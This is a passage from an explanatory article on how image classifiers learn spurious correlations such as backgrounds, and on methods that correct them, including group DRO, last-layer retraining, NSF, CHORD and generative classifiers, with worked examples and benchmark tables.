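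Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or rose slightly. Accuracy on corrupted pictures, renditions and drawings improved in many networks, especially those most sensitive to traces, but sometimes fell in less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Hiding the traces could also make a network worse at detecting AI-generated pictures, since networks that are more sensitive to traces are better at this task.

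### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so 56 water birds on land have little influence among 4,795 pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead. If θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss on one picture, it looks for

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the training pictures in group g)

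In practice, training keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. Here is one step with η = 0.5, equal starting weights and invented losses.

| Group | Share of training pictures | Loss | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
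| Land birds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Water birds on land | 1.2% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Water birds on water | 22.0% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For water birds on land, the factor is exp(0.5 × 1.5) = 2.12. The four factors add up to 5.68, so this group's new weight is 2.12/5.68 = 0.37. The group now supplies 72% of the weighted loss, compared with 10% of the ordinary average. If the losses never changed, repeating the step would move nearly all the weight to this group. In real training its loss falls, and the weight starts to shift towards whichever group then has the highest loss.

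The method has little effect if the network fits every training picture, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit by penalising large network weights or stopping training early. They tested both approaches on Waterbirds and the blond-hair task in CelebA.

| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
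|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

The two versions that worked on both datasets lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Preventing a perfect fit isn't enough by itself. Stopping ordinary training early reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, because a network that can't fit every picture fails on the rare ones first.

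Group DRO requires knowing the spurious feature and its value in every training picture. It also can't give weight to a group that has no pictures. In the hardest version of Spawrious, the test pictures show breeds in settings where they never appeared in training. On that version, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, measured a worst-group accuracy of 54.4% for group DRO and 54.9% for ordinary training. Their method trains a second classifier to recognise the setting, and penalises the first whenever the two rely on the same areas of the picture. It reached 66.3%, but with a standard deviation of almost 9 points across three runs. It also needs a label for the setting in every picture.

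### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies birds on mismatched backgrounds may still have learned what the birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey.

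| Backgrounds matching in training | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

On grey backgrounds, all three networks did about equally well, so the biased training sets had hardly damaged their ability to recognise birds. A network's scores for a complete picture were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the log-odds add in the cow and camel example. The failure therefore comes mostly from how the last layer weighs the features, rather than from the features themselves.

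The remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, using a small set of pictures in which all groups are the same size. This takes minutes, even for large networks trained on ImageNet. Pictures the network hasn't seen work better than reused training pictures, probably because the network already fits the training pictures almost perfectly, so they are little help in identifying which features will work on new ones. Someone must know what the spurious feature is, but only has to label it in the small set.

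All these networks had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so some of their ability to recognize birds came from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on two-part pictures like those used by Shah's team, with an easy digit on top and a harder object below. When the digit always matched the label, the network got every picture in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, however, it could identify the lower object with high accuracy if that object was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less accurate on cars and trucks, unless the training set had included a few pictures whose digit didn't match the label.

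Shah's finding that networks relied on the digit alone is therefore more accurate about their answers than about their features. But networks don't always learn useful features that retraining could recover. When Barbu's team retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet, the network still misclassified half of the photographs.

### Finding the groups without labels

In many applications, nobody knows which spurious feature a network uses. An early approach treated the pictures the network got wrong as the rare group. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the pictures that had high loss. This can confuse rare pictures with mislabelled or merely difficult ones.

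Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look instead at where a picture falls among the network's features. Each class has a centre, the average of its pictures' features. If the network relies heavily on backgrounds, a water bird on land will be closer to the centre of the land birds than to that of its own class. The method, called NSF, computes

d(x) = ‖x − C_own‖² − ‖x − C_other‖²

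where x is the picture's features and each C is the centre of a class. It assigns the picture to the rare group if d is positive.

A simplified case shows when this works. Suppose each picture has a bird feature of +1 or −1 and a background feature of +B or −B, and their signs match in a fraction ρ of the pictures. With ρ = 0.95 and B = 2, the class centres are at (1.8, 1) for water birds and (−1.8, −1) for land birds, with the background first. A water bird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from its own centre and 4.0 from the other, so the method finds it. With B = 1, the squared distances are 3.6 and 4.0, so the method misses it. Without noise, the method finds such pictures only when (2ρ − 1)B² exceeds 1. A spurious feature that matches only 60% of the time must therefore be more than 2.2 times as strong as the bird feature, which is why NSF may fail when a bias is weak.

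Once it has the two groups, NSF averages their centres within each class. For the water birds, the midpoint between (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), where the background feature is zero. NSF then learns to rescale the features so that all water birds move towards this point, which shrinks the background feature. Finally, it retrains the last layer with equal numbers of pictures from the two groups.

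The same group extended the idea in November 2026 with a method called CHORD. A rare group that is hard to separate in one network's features may stand out in another's, so Li and colleagues use up to six other networks, including CLIP and DINO, to find ways of splitting each class in two. They then test each split in the original network. If cancelling the difference between the two parts of a class moves misplaced pictures back to their own class, those pictures get extra weight when the last layer is retrained. Replacing the six networks' splits with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the other networks contribute information.

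| Method | Pictures with group labels | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | All | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| NSF | None | 95.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| CHORD | None | 95.5% | 93.1% | 90.8% | 89.1% |

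By these figures, methods without group labels have caught up with methods that use them, but they get some indirect help. NSF and CHORD learn their corrections from the validation pictures, and the Waterbirds validation set has a far larger share of birds on mismatched backgrounds than the training set. The people who assembled it knew what the bias was. Someone who didn't know the bias, and whose validation set came from the same source as the training set, would have fewer exceptions to learn from.

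The methods also helped on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, but with a larger drop in average accuracy. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%. Group DRO, which uses the group labels, reached 74.5% worst-group accuracy and 78.9% average accuracy.

### Classifying with a generative model

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given the picture, and can stop improving once a few cues predict the label. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), what pictures of each class look like, and applies Bayes' rule:

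p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

A generative classifier has to account for both the bird and the lake when it models a picture of a water bird. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li et al.) found that the training signal from typical examples, which soon fades in an ordinary classifier, stayed strong throughout generative training.

One method classifies images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a photograph, the method adds random noise to it and has the model remove the noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error. The method requires no knowledge of the bias. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4% and ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 96.8%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5%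 to 69.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

The baselines are low because the team trained every model from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining. The generative model was also about 15 times the size of a ResNet-50, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. The main drawback is speed, because with 1,000 classes and, say, 50 noise samples per class, classifying a single photograph takes 50,000 passes through the network. In December 2025, Li's team said that using such classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation.

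### Building in rotation

If a rotated picture should always keep its label, engineers can build that rule into the network. A simple way is to run a network f on the picture at four angles and average the scores:

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(R₉₀x) + f(R₁₈₀x) + f(R₂₇₀x)]

Here R₉₀x is the picture x rotated by 90 degrees, and so on. Suppose f gives "mug" a score of 0.9 for the upright picture and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for the others. The average is 0.45 whichever of the four pictures is the input, because the same four scores are averaged. More elaborate designs rotate the network's filters instead of the picture. Perin and Deny's results on handwritten digits suggest why this should help, since ordinary networks failed to apply what they had learned about rotation from one digit to another.

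The designer needs to know only that rotation never changes the label, not how orientation and label are linked in the training set. If rotation does change the label, accuracy suffers. For example, such a network can't tell a 6 from a 9. The averaged version also takes four times as much computation, and it covers only image-plane rotation in steps of 90 degrees, so it wouldn't help with objects turned in depth, as in ObjectNet.

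### When one shortcut replaces another

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", the 2023 paper that introduced the ImageNet-W watermark test, reported that suppressing one shortcut tends to strengthen others. For example, training against texture increased the gain from the carton watermark. This is probably because training puts less pressure on a network to learn other cues once it has learned one that works, such as the background. If an engineer randomises the backgrounds, that pressure stays strong until the network learns another cue, which may be the animal's shape or a watermark.

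Roder and Schweighofer may have seen a case of this. They trained a network on Waterbirds, again without the mismatched birds, but blended the pictures together, covered parts of them with pieces of other pictures and randomly recoloured them. Worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect these changes made the network rely more on the background, though they haven't tested this.

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite for camera traces. The layer they trained to hide JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. This result is compatible with the 2023 finding, although they present it as a contradiction. Compression, resizing and camera type all leave marks in the faint detail of a picture, so a method that suppresses such detail weakens all of them, whereas texture and a watermark have much less in common. Stojnić's team measured only other camera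 and file traces, so their result doesn't show whether the network came to rely more on backgrounds or watermarks.

CHORD offers some evidence, from speech rather than images, that one correction can help with several biases at once. Li and colleagues trained a single model to recognise emotions in actors' voices and grouped the recordings in five ways: by sex, by race, by age in two different ways, and by sex and race combined. Worst-group accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points across the five groupings.

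### From Waterbirds to natural shifts

Waterbirds has one known bias with two values, and its pictures are artificial. Real changes in the data usually involve several features that nobody has listed. The comparison by Li and colleagues includes two such cases. Camelyon tests tumour detection in tissue samples from a new hospital, and FMoW tests classification of satellite images from later years, scored on the region where the model performs worst. None of the methods used group labels or training on ImageNet. "Learning from Failure" trains a deliberately biased network to pick out the examples to emphasise when training a second network.

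| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% | 66.3% | 31.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class only | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% |

Just Train Twice scores 86.7% on Waterbirds in the comparison published with CHORD, where it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used group labels to choose its settings. Here, without either, it scores 32.9%, hardly better than ordinary training. Last-layer retraining drops from 92.9% to 31.6%. Much of the success of these methods on Waterbirds therefore depends on pretraining and on knowing the bias. On Camelyon, both methods that train a second network to focus on difficult examples scored about 12 points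 lower than ordinary training, possibly because the difficult examples there have little to do with the differences between hospitals.

The generative classifier did best on both natural shifts, FMoW and Camelyon. On FMoW, its gain was about what its higher ordinary accuracy would predict, so it showed no effective robustness, meaning accuracy under the shift beyond that prediction. It may have had some on Camelyon, but the results varied too much from run to run to be sure.
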